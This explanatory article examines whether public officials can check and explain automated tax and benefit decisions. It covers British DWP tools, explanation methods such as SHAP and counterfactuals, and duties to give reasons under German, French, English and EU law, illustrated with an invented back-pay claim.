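# Whether public officials can meaningfully review and explain algorithmic decisions

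## How automated tax and benefit decisions are made, and where officials come in

Tax offices and benefit agencies assess how much tax a person owes or how much benefit a person is due. In many countries software now does part or all of this work, partly because there are so many assessments to make. In Great Britain the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers the state pension and other benefits to around 23 million people, and it spent £309.5 billion on welfare payments in 2025–26, according to *DWP's approach to innovation*, an October 2026 report by the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) studied four areas of Danish administration and found that in three of them software produced 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions on its own. One of these three, property valuation for tax, accounts for about 1.7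 million decisions a year.

Someone in the authority still has to answer for each result, usually an official with no training in computing. That official needs to be able to find and correct a wrong result, and to tell the person affected why the authority decided as it did. Some officials can do one but not the other. An official who recalculates an award by hand and gets the same figure has checked the arithmetic, but may be unable to say why the authority counted a certain payment as income. A colleague who knows the income rule thoroughly may have no way to tell that the employer sent in the wrong number.

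### Decisions and discretion

An administrative decision is a public authority's legally binding determination of what the law allows or requires for a particular person or firm. Examples include granting unemployment benefit and refusing permission to build a house. Much of what an authority does with a person's file does not count as a decision. Selecting a claim for a check, for instance, is ordinarily a step towards a decision, because it changes nobody's rights. The distinction matters because the right to challenge an authority usually depends on there being a decision, and what counts as one can be unexpected. In Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, an award can go up or down because new earnings data have arrived from the tax authority. That change "does not constitute a decision", according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a joint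 report by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council.

Discretion is the room that the law leaves an official to choose between several lawful outcomes. Multiplying a person's earnings by a percentage fixed in a regulation involves no discretion, while deciding whether to waive a debt because the debtor is ill often involves a good deal. Some questions fall in between, such as whether two people live together as a couple, where the law has one right answer in theory but an official has to weigh evidence to reach it. Where a statute does grant discretion, the authority must not "fetter" it by following a fixed policy so rigidly that nobody considers the individual case. Software that cannot depart from a guideline is therefore a legal problem in some areas and harmless in others, as Roehl and Crompvoets note. The usual assumption is that highly structured decisions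 with good data suit automation and that complex ones need a person.

In an automated decision, software produces the decision without an official considering the case. In a partly automated decision, an official decides after software has supplied a calculation, score or recommendation. The output is whatever the software returns for the case, whether an amount, a score, a flag or a draft text.

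### Calculators, scores and drafted text

The oldest kind of software in this field is the fixed-rule calculator. Programmers write the legal rule as a series of instructions, and the same inputs always give the same amount. Universal Credit uses a calculator of this kind to work out each month's entitlement from data on a person's finances and circumstances. Anyone who has the inputs and the rule could redo the calculation on paper, but an official may see only the total. The inputs may come from another authority's database, and the programmers will have chosen one reading of the statute, which the official's screen may not show. An authority can fix this by displaying the steps of the calculation.

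Statistical models instead return a score that estimates how likely a case is to belong to some category, and the authority acts on cases that score above a threshold. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a simple model on the Universal Credit "journal", the online system through which claimants and staff exchange messages. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes software that searches messages for listed words and phrases, multiplies what it finds by weights to estimate the probability that a message is urgent, and flags the message if the result exceeds the threshold. An official with the list and the weights could follow every step. Explaining why one phrase weighs more than another is harder, since the weights can change whenever the department retrains the model.

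Machine learning classifiers are harder for officials to understand. Developers fit such a model to past cases with known outcomes, and it then gives a probability for each new case, often by combining many features in ways that no short rule captures. DWP uses one on requests for advances, which are loans to support people until their first Universal Credit payment. In its public record of December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP discloses that the output is the probability that a request is fraudulent and that the inputs are characteristics of the claim. It withholds the architecture, the development data and most other technical details under a freedom of information exemption. An official may therefore be unable to understand a score because the mathematics is hard to summarise or because the authority has chosen not to disclose it.

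DWP hides the risk score from the officials who review referrals. They do not learn that the model produced a referral, and they receive a mixture of high-risk requests and others from a control group. The department presents this as a guard against bias, and it is a sensible one, because officials who do not know the score cannot simply defer to it. However, they also cannot tell a claimant why the request was held up.

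An amount is right or wrong under the law, but a score can be a good estimate across thousands of cases and still mislead about an individual claimant. DWP reports that its model is about three times better at identifying fraud risk than random selection, but the yield is small. According to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from the department's most senior civil servant, officials rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone.

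Language models, which generate text by predicting likely continuations of the preceding text, can draft a letter or summarise a file. Their output is easy to read, but no official can trace a given sentence back to a rule, and a fluent paragraph about an award may cite grounds that played no part in the calculation. Authorities have not adopted these models everywhere. DWP considered large language models for its journal messages tool but was not using them when it published its record of that tool, *Urgent Journal Messages*.

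### One claim, from data feed to court

An invented case makes it easier to see where an official can act. A claimant receives a benefit of 600 a month, and every unit of extra earnings reduces the award by half a unit. One month the employer's payroll feed shows 400 of back pay, a one-off payment for work in earlier months. The software treats it as monthly earnings, so the award falls to

600 − 0.5 × 400 = 400.

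A statistical model had also given the claim a risk score of 0.81, above the threshold of 0.75, so the claim went to an official for checking. The score did not affect the amount. The arithmetic is correct, but whether back pay belongs in this month's earnings is open to dispute. If it does not, the amount is 200 too low.

In Britain, automated benefit decisions start with the payroll data that employers upload to HM Revenue and Customs. Mears (2024) explains in *You reap what you code* that Universal Credit takes employees' earnings directly from this data, one of several steps that the Department for Work and Pensions has automated. Human Rights Watch has criticised the arrangement because the earnings figure is sometimes wrong, which makes the award swing sharply from month to month. In the invented case, the first person who could notice that the 400 is back pay is the employer's payroll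 clerk, who works for neither department.

Officials take part in the next step, the calculation, only if something sends them the case. In the Danish systems, this happens when data are missing or the case is complex enough to call for discretion. The official then carries out the step that the software suggests and returns the case to it. Neither condition would catch the back pay, because a number arrived in the right field at the right time and the software treats the case as complete.

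The score prompts a human review. The nearest British counterpart is the Targeted Case Review, in which staff check Universal Credit claims for errors. They completed 923,630 reviews in 2024–25 and found errors, including underpayments, in 20 per cent of them, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that no algorithm had a part in choosing the claims, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). By November 2026 the department was testing an AI model for that purpose, while saying that staff would make all the decisions, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported. A month earlier, the department had told a member of Parliament that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's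 *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The two statements are compatible because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need not lead to an investigation, but the earlier statement rules out only direct referrals.

An official reviewing the hypothetical claim could find the mistake by asking for a payslip, but whether they ask depends on what they are looking for. An official checking for undeclared income would compare the claimant's account with the payroll feed, see 400 in both, and quite possibly close the file.

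Scoring also determines which cases officials never see. In its record of the advances model, DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions, but it also compares the waiting time for flagged requests with that for requests "that are approved automatically". These approvals are automated decisions, even though they favour the claimant. Officials review cases where the authority suspects it is about to pay too much, but not automatic payments that are too low.

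Then the authority tells the claimant the result. Much of the letter or online statement is likely to be template text, written in advance for many cases, with the amount filled in. An official may add a sentence, or may never see the notice. In *Computer says no* (2023), a study of the information that Universal Credit claimants receive, the charity Child Poverty Action Group complains that people have "to guess at and grope for" things that should be clear. The invented claimant learns that the award is 400 and that earnings were 400. Unless the notice also shows which payment the authority counted, the claimant may not connect the drop with the back pay.

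If the claimant objects, the next stage is usually internal reconsideration by the same authority. British claimants whose award changed because of the earnings feed must first obtain a decision, because the change itself was not one. JUSTICE and AJC count this as a further stage in the process of redress. Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code* (2023) explains that the department can alter a decision that rests on an error of fact or law, so the reconsidering official has the power to restore the 600. To do so, the official needs to know that the 400 was back pay, that the treatment of back pay is a legal question, and that one answer to it is already built into the software.

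After that the dispute goes to a tribunal or court outside the authority. In an appeal on the merits, a tribunal decides the matter afresh. It can look at the payslip, hear the claimant, form its own view of the facts and replace 400 with 600. Judicial review is narrower. A court examines whether the decision was lawful, which means whether the authority read the statute correctly, followed a fair procedure, considered what it had to and acted within the bounds of reason. If the court finds a fault, it will normally quash the decision and send it back to the authority, which may lawfully reach the same result again if it corrects the fault. Countries divide appeal and judicial review differently, and in some a single administrative court does both. For the invented claimant, an appeal is the natural way to correct one month's award. Judicial review suits a challenge to the practice of treating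 everyone's back pay as monthly earnings, or to the use of the risk score, because a person cannot normally appeal against being selected for a check.

Claimants in cases of this last sort rarely have the information they need. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, keeps a register that listed 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025. It is studying what a claimant needs to know about such a system, and at what stage, to bring an effective case. The authority holds much of this information and owes the court a duty of candour in judicial review, so its officials have to explain software they may never have seen in use.

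## Explaining an output and giving a reason for a decision

The reasons for an administrative decision are the facts the authority found, the legal rule it applied and the link between them. An explanation of an output describes how software got from the input data to its result. People use the word "explanation" for both, and a single letter may contain both, but a claimant may receive one without the other.

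Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019), in *What's in the Box?*, take an example from Danish social law, which requires municipalities to compensate parents who lose earnings because they look after a seriously ill child at home. A municipality that refuses because the illness is not serious enough should name the provision, set out the relevant facts about the illness and say why those facts fall outside the provision. The parent then knows what to dispute, and might correct the facts with a new medical report or have a lawyer argue for a wider reading of "serious". Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, define the duty to give reasons in much the same way and link it to citizens' need to understand a decision in order to contest it.

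An official can often give such reasons without being able to explain the software. Suppose a risk score flags a claim for review. The official asks for bank statements, finds wages from a second job and reduces the award under the earnings rule. The wages, the rule and the calculation are the full reasons for the reduction, even if nobody in the authority knows how the model produced the score. An authority can also explain an output completely but give wrong reasons for the decision, or none. The invented claim with 400 of back pay contains an example of each.

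### The back-pay claim

The claim had a risk score of 0.81, above the threshold of 0.75. Suppose the authority's software can split the score into parts. An ordinary claim with nothing unusual about it scores 0.30, and three features of this claim account for the rest:

0.30 (base) + 0.30 (change in income) + 0.15 (change of address) + 0.06 (late form) = 0.81.

We assume for now that the model adds these numbers up. Without the change of address, the score would have been 0.66, below the threshold, and no official would have looked at the claim. The authority can therefore explain exactly why it selected this claimant, but that explanation has no bearing on how much benefit is due. The benefit rule in the example refers to earnings and does not mention addresses, and a claimant who has moved house and filed a form late is entitled to the same amount as one who has done neither. An official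 who wrote that the award had fallen because of the move would be wrong in law, even though the model added 0.15 to the score for it.

The calculation that cut the award from 600 to 400 concerns entitlement, and the authority can explain every step of it. But suppose the law assigns back pay to the months in which the person did the work. Then the claimant earned nothing this month, the finding that they earned 400 is false, and the award should have been 600. The software applied the formula correctly to a wrong fact. The authority could still give reasons in the proper form, with a fact, a rule and a link between them, but they would be bad reasons. A claimant who could see the 400 in earnings and where it came from could challenge them.

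Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formalise this situation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish the decision that a person's true data would warrant from the decision the authority made using the data it held. If the person can prove the true values, and the same model would then give a different result, the authority ought to change its decision by its own standards, since it can hardly reject a model it relies on. To make this argument, the person needs to know which data the authority used and be able to try the calculation with other values. The paper is about machine learning classifiers, but the argument applies just as well to a fixed formula.

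*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation describes what a model computes, but that justifying a claim about the world requires evidence from the world. For a benefit office, that evidence might be a payslip.

### Feature attribution and counterfactuals

A feature attribution divides the score among the model's inputs. SHAP, a popular method, does this with a rule from game theory for sharing credit. It measures how much the model's result changes when a feature is added to a group of others, repeats this for every possible group, and averages the changes. Another method, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The formula shows whether each feature raises or lowers the result for cases close to this one.

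A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input data would have changed the result, for example, "If you had not moved, we would not have selected your claim." An algorithm usually searches for the smallest change that would have done so. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that such explanations are easy to produce and understand, and that nobody has to look inside the model.

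Many counterfactuals can be true at once. In the example, removing the income change gives 0.51, removing the move gives 0.66, and removing the late form gives 0.75, which is not above the threshold. Any one of these changes would have kept the claim out of the checks. An authority that wanted to avoid awkward questions could mention only the late form, which is the smallest change and sounds like the claimant's own fault. Huang and Grote would let people rely on any counterfactual that involves a feature the authority should not have used, even if it is not the smallest change. If a change of address partly stands in for ethnicity, for example, the claimant needs the address counterfactual. But the number of tests needed to check for this grows quickly, because the features may matter only in combination. Three suspect features make 7 combinations to test, and ten make 1,023.

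Huang and Grote also distinguish advice about the next decision, called recourse, from grounds for revoking the last one. "File your form on time" is recourse, and giving that advice means assuming the authority was right. Counterfactuals are also poor at exposing errors in the data. The award would have been 600 if earnings had been zero, but knowing this doesn't reveal that the 400 was back pay.

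So far the model has been one that adds. Suppose instead that it treats a change in income and a change of address as largely the same signal, because both often come with a new job. On its own the income change adds 0.42 and the move adds 0.27, but together they add only 0.45. SHAP averages over the orders in which the features could arrive:

| Order | Income change adds | Change of address adds |
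|---|---|---|
| Income change first | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Change of address first | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.15 |

With the late form still adding 0.06, the official's screen would show the same split as before. But without the move, the score would now be 0.30 + 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.78, so the authority would have selected the claim anyway. If the official subtracted the 0.15 and told the claimant that the authority would not have selected the claim without the move, that would be false, even though the software had calculated every share correctly.

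This is a small example of a general problem with explanations that software constructs after the fact. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model may be a decision tree of any size, its SHAP values for one case do not narrow down how it behaves on others. The same is true of counterfactuals if the model may be any smooth function. Both become informative once the user knows that the model is simple, for example that the tree is shallow or that the score cannot jump between similar cases. An official can therefore learn something from a chart of SHAP values for a short scoring rule, while an identical chart for a large model may support no conclusion about how it treats any other claim.

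According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), SHAP can hide discrimination because it divides credit between a protected characteristic and its stand-ins according to how they correlate, whatever the real cause. Requiring the most faithful explanation would still leave the authority room to choose, because measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, a problem addressed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that post-hoc explanation methods are unsuitable for meeting legal transparency duties, because the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it usually have opposed interests. An authority and a claimant have such opposed interests when they dispute a benefit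 debt.

Even an accurate explanation of an output may not show whether the output is correct. Suppose an attribution shows that reporting new income promptly raised a claimant's risk score. An official would rightly suspect a fault in the model, but Freiesleben and colleagues show that this proves only that the model is wrong about some similar cases, and it may still be right about this one. They suggest instead training several equally good models and checking whether they agree about the claimant. If six out of ten would select the claim and four would not, at least four of the ten are wrong, whichever answer is correct. The claimant then has a serious argument, unless the authority has grounds for preferring its own model. An official with no training in computing could probably make more use of the count of models on each side than of a chart of each factor's share of the score.

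### Why the law asks for reasons

Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, is said to have advised a colonial governor with no legal training never to give reasons for his judgments, because the judgments would probably be right but the reasons would certainly be wrong. The Mozilla Foundation retells the story in an article on public-sector algorithms. The advice assumes that getting the result right is all that matters, and people who defend accurate but opaque software sometimes assume the same.

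Administrative law now has several answers to Mansfield's advice against giving reasons. The practical one is that officials decide better when they have to write down why. Having to write "the claimant earned 400 in March" can prompt an official to ask whether the work was done in March, and that prompt is lost when software prints the breakdown automatically. Reasons also let the person contest the decision and let a tribunal review it. The Mozilla Foundation lists public confidence as another benefit, because published reasons show whether an authority applies the law carefully and consistently.

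Information that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. General information about a system's accuracy might be enough to sustain public confidence, but it would not help a claimant find a wrong figure. Being able to understand a decision also does not guarantee that anyone will correct its errors. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, treats the intelligibility of government as a precondition of accountability, which also requires someone with the power to review decisions and impose sanctions.

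The remaining purpose of giving reasons is to treat people as agents who can follow an argument and answer it. A state that takes money from people without telling them why treats them as things to be administered. On this view, the authority owes the claimant reasons even when the decision is correct and no appeal could succeed.

### The argument against inscrutable predictions

Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) base their case in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* mainly on respect for the person. They call an algorithm inscrutable if nobody can independently verify its predictions on receiving them.

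1. An authority that uses state power against a person should give that person reasons, partly because doing so respects them as a rational agent.
2. Respect of this kind calls for reasons for the particular decision. A general account of how the authority works does not provide them.
3. The reasons that count are motivating reasons, meaning the considerations that the decision-maker believed to favour the decision.
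4. An inscrutable algorithm does not disclose any such considerations for its prediction.
5. An official who gives the prediction real weight cannot supply them either, because the official does not know what the prediction rests on.
6. So whenever an authority relies on such a prediction, the person affected loses something, even if the prediction is accurate.

A motivating reason can be false. For example, an official might cut an award because they mistakenly believe that 400 of back pay was this month's earnings. The official can state this reason, and the claimant can then correct it.

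Some defenders of these systems reply that programmers can explain how they designed and tested the model. Sarid and Ben-Zvi respond by imagining an official who refuses a benefit and, when the claimant asks why, explains only who appointed her, under which law, and how she guards against bias. Her answer may reassure the claimant, but it doesn't explain why she refused the benefit.

A subtler defence is that a tool's good record is a reason to follow it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that an authority may sometimes act on such indirect reasons, for instance when there is no further evidence and it still has to choose. With a prediction, however, there is further evidence, because particular facts about the person produced the result. The authority acts on those facts without being able to name them.

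The article is less clear about which systems it covers. It exempts predictions that a person can check, such as a face match, and this exemption follows from the definition. But it also exempts models whose design the authority can explain, such as one that selects people for tax audits. That second exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument about the imaginary official. How the authority uses the prediction seems to matter more. The score in the back-pay claim led only to a check, so an official could give full reasons for the award without mentioning the score. The claimant would lack reasons only for the check. If an official refused an advance payment because the score was high, the refusal would be based on the undisclosed considerations, and the argument would fully apply.

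The sociologist Max Weber called the modern world "disenchanted" because people believe they could find out how things work if they wanted to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi warn that, in the long term, widespread use of inscrutable predictions might cause people to lose that belief in their dealings with the state, which they call re-enchantment. They think faster and more accurate services may well justify this loss. Their evidence comes largely from how people talk about commercial technology, such as the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", so their claims about public administration remain conjecture.

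### The human standard and the administrative Turing test

Olsen and colleagues share a premise with Sarid and Ben-Zvi but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Nobody expects a caseworker to describe the activity of their neurons, because even an accurate description would not connect the decision to the law. Olsen and colleagues think the mathematics inside a model is irrelevant for the same reason. The law already requires a statement of the legal grounds, the important facts and the link between them. They argue that if a decision meets that standard, it should not matter whether software helped to prepare it, and that a stricter rule for machines would hold back useful technology. They compare this to a translator revising a machine translation, where the finished text is no worse for having started that way.

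Sarid and Ben-Zvi would say that the comparison with neurons leaves out the considerations that a caseworker took to favour the decision, which are what the law is concerned with. An opaque model has only a counterpart to the neurons. The translator example gives some support to both sides. A translator can check every sentence of the draft against the original text. An official can likewise honestly give the draft's reasons as their own if they have read the file and found that the draft is right about the illness, but not if they have read only the draft.

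Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test" to keep quality up. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge machine intelligence by whether a questioner can tell a machine's written answers from a person's. In perhaps 10 per cent of cases, a caseworker and an algorithm would each draft a decision. A second caseworker would receive both drafts in a standard format, without knowing which was which, and base the final decision on the more convincing one. The final version would be added to the algorithm's training data. Under a related proposal, people would draft decisions from scratch in perhaps 20 per cent of all cases, so that the algorithm could follow changes in how cases are decided.

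A text could pass this test without stating the real ground for the decision. Olsen and colleagues mention that an algorithm might learn to rely on distinctive punctuation in the case notes. Suppose an algorithm classes a child's illness as not serious because of how one doctor punctuates. It then drafts a refusal that cites the correct provision, summarises the symptoms fairly and compares the illness with others, all in the style of earlier refusals. The second caseworker finds the draft convincing and signs it, but nothing in the letter shows that the doctor's punctuation changed the result.

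The test can also miss a mistake of fact. In the back-pay claim, the human drafter and the algorithm would both start from the payroll feed and wrongly state that the claimant had earned 400. The second caseworker could not tell the two drafts apart.

Olsen and his co-authors have a partial defence. The decision belongs to the caseworker who signs it, and if that person has weighed the medical evidence and agrees that the illness is not serious, the letter states the real ground of the decision, whatever made the algorithm propose it. This is a good answer, but the test measures which draft the caseworker preferred, not whether they weighed the evidence. Officials might also simply sign what the software drafts, but Olsen and his co-authors reply that this does harm only if the drafts are of lower legal quality than human ones.

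Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, rejects that reply. He thinks that a legitimate decision requires somebody to have considered the person's case, and he cites an Australian judgment in which a minister had wrongly relied on a summary of the submissions he had a duty to consider. He worries that language models that draft benefit rulings supply plausible reasons when nobody has reasoned about the case. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on the duty to give reasons in EU law, observes that the existing controls on public power developed around human decision-makers. Holding the text to the human standard may therefore not be enough if that standard rests on the assumption that a person thought about the case before writing.

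The double drafts could still be useful, because the second caseworker has a reason to open the file when the two disagree about the outcome. An authority could also find the punctuation problem by changing the punctuation and running the case again.

### When officials rationalise

Human officials also give reasons that are not their real ones. An official who distrusts a claimant may decide to refuse the claim and then look for a provision to justify it, perhaps without noticing. If so, demanding the real reason from software looks like a double standard, and Huang and Grote describe critics who attack the idea of a right to explanation on this basis.

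Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that a mistaken or dishonest account in one case does not make human reasoning inscrutable in general. People usually know roughly why they acted, others can question them, and lawyers can criticise an official's reasoning because they think in the same way. Courts can examine that reasoning too. American judges, for example, can look behind the official record where there is strong evidence of bad faith. The strength of this reply depends on how often officials know their own reasons. That is an empirical question, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi rely on the ordinary assumption that officials do know them.

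However, stated reasons have value even when they are insincere. If an official cut the award out of dislike and then cited earnings of 400, the claimant can still win with a payslip that disproves the figure, because the authority has committed itself to a fact and a rule that somebody else can check. A machine-drafted letter that states the fact and the rule gives the claimant the same chance to challenge the decision.

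Whether a stated reason is sincere matters more when the complaint is prejudice or an improper purpose, because a respectable reason can hide either. Software may be easier to test for this than an official. An authority can rerun a model on the same case with the claimant's address removed, but an official can't forget the address and decide again. Huang and Grote propose letting people submit a limited number of such altered cases themselves. This would help only if the authority gave claimants access to the model and somebody knew which feature to change.

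## Duties to give reasons for tax and benefit assessments

Most countries with a general statute on administrative procedure require authorities to give reasons for decisions that go against someone. Some require the reasons to come with the notice, while others let the authority wait until the person asks for them or even sues. Many also hold tax offices to a weaker duty than benefit agencies. These duties add to the rights to information in data protection law, and they apply whether or not an authority uses software.

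Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* compares how lawyers from several legal systems would treat a restaurant owner who applies for a pandemic bonus on a government website. A page on the site states that she does not qualify, without giving a reason or allowing her to correct the form. The example comes from a real Dutch case. The lawyers disagree about whether such a page is itself a decision, but Conticelli sees agreement that the owner could probably challenge a refusal made without reasons or a hearing.

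Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. Both provisions bind the Union's own institutions, which do not collect income tax or pay unemployment benefit. A similar general principle binds national offices when they apply EU law.

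In *An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and lawyers from other countries discuss an invented taxpayer, Mrs Lupin. A data-mining program flags her as a possible fraudster, and the tax office demands more tax and a penalty but cannot explain why. Leonardo Parona, who covers EU law, moves the case to a field the Union supervises directly, such as financial markets. He concludes that an institution that merely deferred to the program would breach both articles, even if an official had overseen the output. The Charter also has some influence on national offices. The Italian contributor, Stefano D'Ancona, reports that a Naples court cited Article 41 in 2022 when it held that using an algorithm does not reduce an Italian authority's duty to give reasons.

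### Germany's exceptions for mass and computer-made notices

Section 39 of the German Administrative Procedure Act requires written decisions to include reasons stating the main facts and legal grounds. If the authority had discretion, the reasons should also show the considerations it worked from. The Act does not cover tax or social benefits, which have their own procedural codes with similar wording. Tax offices follow section 121 of the Fiscal Code, and benefit agencies follow section 35 of Book X of the Social Code. The states' own procedure statutes largely repeat the federal Act word for word or refer to it, according to BMI's *Administrative Procedures Act* (1976), the interior ministry's introduction to the law.

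An authority may leave out the reasons if it grants what the person applied for, or if the person already knows its view of the facts and the law. It may also leave them out when it issues similar decisions in large numbers or uses automatic equipment to issue them, provided that the circumstances of the individual case do not call for reasons. Article 39 of the *BayVwVfG*, the Bavarian statute, contains the same exception. Under this proviso, an authority cannot omit reasons merely because a computer produced the notice. It must also judge that the particular recipient does not need them, which is hard when no official has looked at the case. In practice, the authority has to judge this in advance for whole categories of notice.

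The exception is much older than machine learning. Ludwigs and Velling trace the German debate about partly automated decisions to the 1950s, when authorities began using mainframe computers for mass procedures. They note that the 1976 Act already provided for decisions made with automatic equipment, a term it did not clearly define. Mainframes then applied fixed rules, so a notice without reasons usually omitted only arithmetic. The wording is broad enough to also cover decisions based on a statistical score, and a notice without reasons would omit much more in those cases.

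Later legislation also restricts full automation. Section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, as published by the justice ministry (BMJ), permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. The tax and social codes are more permissive and let software decide alone unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a free-text field of the tax return. Discretion also limits the use of standard forms. A German tax office cannot normally seize a debtor's bank balance with a form alone, because it must explain how it exercised its discretion.

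The duty to give reasons is light for ordinary tax notices. Section 121 requires reasons only where the recipient needs them to understand the notice, and if the tax office accepts the return as filed, the taxpayer already has the figures. The duty becomes important when the office departs from the return. A Bavarian court applied the section in a dispute over interest on trade tax, *Berichtigung eines fehlerhaften Zinsbescheids zur Gewerbesteuer und Rückforderung bereits ausgezahlter Erstattungszinsen rechtmäßig* (2025). Under the court's standard, the recipient needs enough of the facts and law to understand the measure and check whether it is correct.

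Benefit notices have to meet a stricter standard, at least for pensions. The Bundessozialgericht (2022), Germany's highest social security court, considered a disability pension notice written under a reform whose motto was "explain instead of calculate". The pension insurer had shortened its standard text and left out several calculation sheets to make the notice easier to read. The court held that pension notices need fuller reasons than many other decisions, because people live on the pension for years and the calculation covers decades of work. It required that someone with no special knowledge of pension law be able to follow and check the basis of the amount.

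The court then applied this standard to each part of the calculation. A German pension is the product of the person's earnings points, a factor for the type of pension and a current monetary value per point. For each year of contributions,

points = the person's insured earnings ÷ the average earnings of all insured people.

Pension points for a year were calculated by dividing the claimant's earnings by the average, so someone who earned 30,000 when the average was 40,000 would get 0.75 points. The notice explained this with examples and attached the claimant's earnings record, but did not list the yearly averages. The court accepted that, because she could look them up and do the division herself. It did not accept the passage on the years she had spent raising children. That passage gave a total and said only that the insurer had determined further points, so she could not tell whether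 she had received the full 0.0833 points a month or a capped amount. The insurer had to show which rule it had applied, though not every step of the arithmetic. The claimant still lost, because she was by then claiming only her costs and the defect had plainly not affected the pension.

In the invented back-pay claim, the award fell from 600 to 400 because the software counted 400 of back pay as this month's earnings. A German agency could probably make that change without first asking the claimant. Section 24 of Book X, in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's edition (*SGB X*), allows an authority to skip the hearing when it adjusts an income-dependent benefit to changed circumstances. The notice might then be the claimant's first chance to spot the mistake. If it gave only the total earnings and the new award, it would, like the passage about child-raising, give a figure without showing how the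 authority had classified the underlying facts. The agency might rely on the exception for automated notices, but even then Book X lets the recipient demand written reasons within a year. The Fiscal Code gives taxpayers no such right.

### France's added disclosure for algorithms

French law also imposes a general duty to give reasons. Article L211-2 of the Code of relations between the public and the administration requires reasons for individual decisions that go against a person, including the refusal of a benefit that the law grants to everyone who meets its conditions. Article L211-5 requires the reasons to be in writing and to state the legal and factual grounds for the decision.

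A 2016 reform added a duty to disclose algorithms. Under Article L311-3-1, an individual decision taken on the basis of algorithmic processing must carry an explicit statement telling the person so. The person can then ask for the rules that define the processing and the main features of its use. An implementing article, R311-3-1-2, lists what the authority has to supply in intelligible form:

- how far, and in what way, the processing contributed to the decision
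- the data it used and where they came from
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations it carried out

This explains an output, and for a fixed formula it could be very useful. The back-pay claimant would learn that the software took earnings of 400 from the employer's payroll feed and deducted half. The source matters most, because it would lead the claimant to ask the employer and discover that the 400 was back pay. The disclosure would not justify counting back pay in the month it was paid. That is a point of law, which the authority would have to address in its ordinary reasons.

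The disclosure duty has exceptions for several kinds of official secrecy, including secrecy that protects the detection and prevention of offences. French law authorises the tax administration to run a data-mining system that models fraudulent behaviour. Maximilien Lanna, the French contributor to the study by Zußner and Wang, concludes that Mrs Lupin could not obtain the source code of such a system. She would still win her case, because the tax office normally has to establish that a correction to a taxpayer's figures is valid and always bears the burden of proof for a penalty, and a flag from a secret program would not be enough for either. The office should also have sent her a proposed correction to comment on, and it has to give reasons if it rejects a claim.

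Defenders of the exemption usually argue that people who knew the factors and weights could arrange their affairs to stay below the threshold. This is plausible for a tax fraud model, and secrecy does limited harm as long as the authority must prove the debt with other evidence. In the back-pay claim, the exemption would hide what went into the risk score but not the reasons for the award. Secrecy would do more harm if the authority withheld a payment because of the score.

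### England and Australia: no general duty at common law

English common law, which judges develop case by case, imposes no general duty to give reasons, but courts imply one where fairness demands it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving mandatory life sentences why he had departed from the period in custody that the judges recommended. A person who relies on the common law therefore has to argue that fairness requires reasons before getting any.

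Regulations give benefit claimants a stronger right to reasons. For Universal Credit and several other benefits, regulation 51 of the Decisions and Appeals Regulations 2013 requires the Department for Work and Pensions to notify people of any decision they can appeal. If the notice contains no reasons, it must tell them that they can ask for a written statement of reasons within one month. The department must then provide the statement within 14 days or as soon as practicable afterwards. The regulation does not specify how detailed the statement must be.

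The right to reasons applies only to an appealable decision. A change driven by the payroll feed is not one, so the back-pay claimant would have to ask for a decision before requesting reasons. Someone who does not know that the payroll figure can be disputed has little cause to ask for a decision.

HM Revenue and Customs has lighter duties when it assesses tax. Under section 30A of the Taxes Management Act 1970, a notice of assessment must give its date of issue and the time limit for an appeal. When an officer closes an enquiry into a tax return, the closure notice must state the officer's conclusions, which can be much shorter than a statement of reasons. The taxpayer can then challenge the amount before a tribunal, which hears evidence and decides how much is due.

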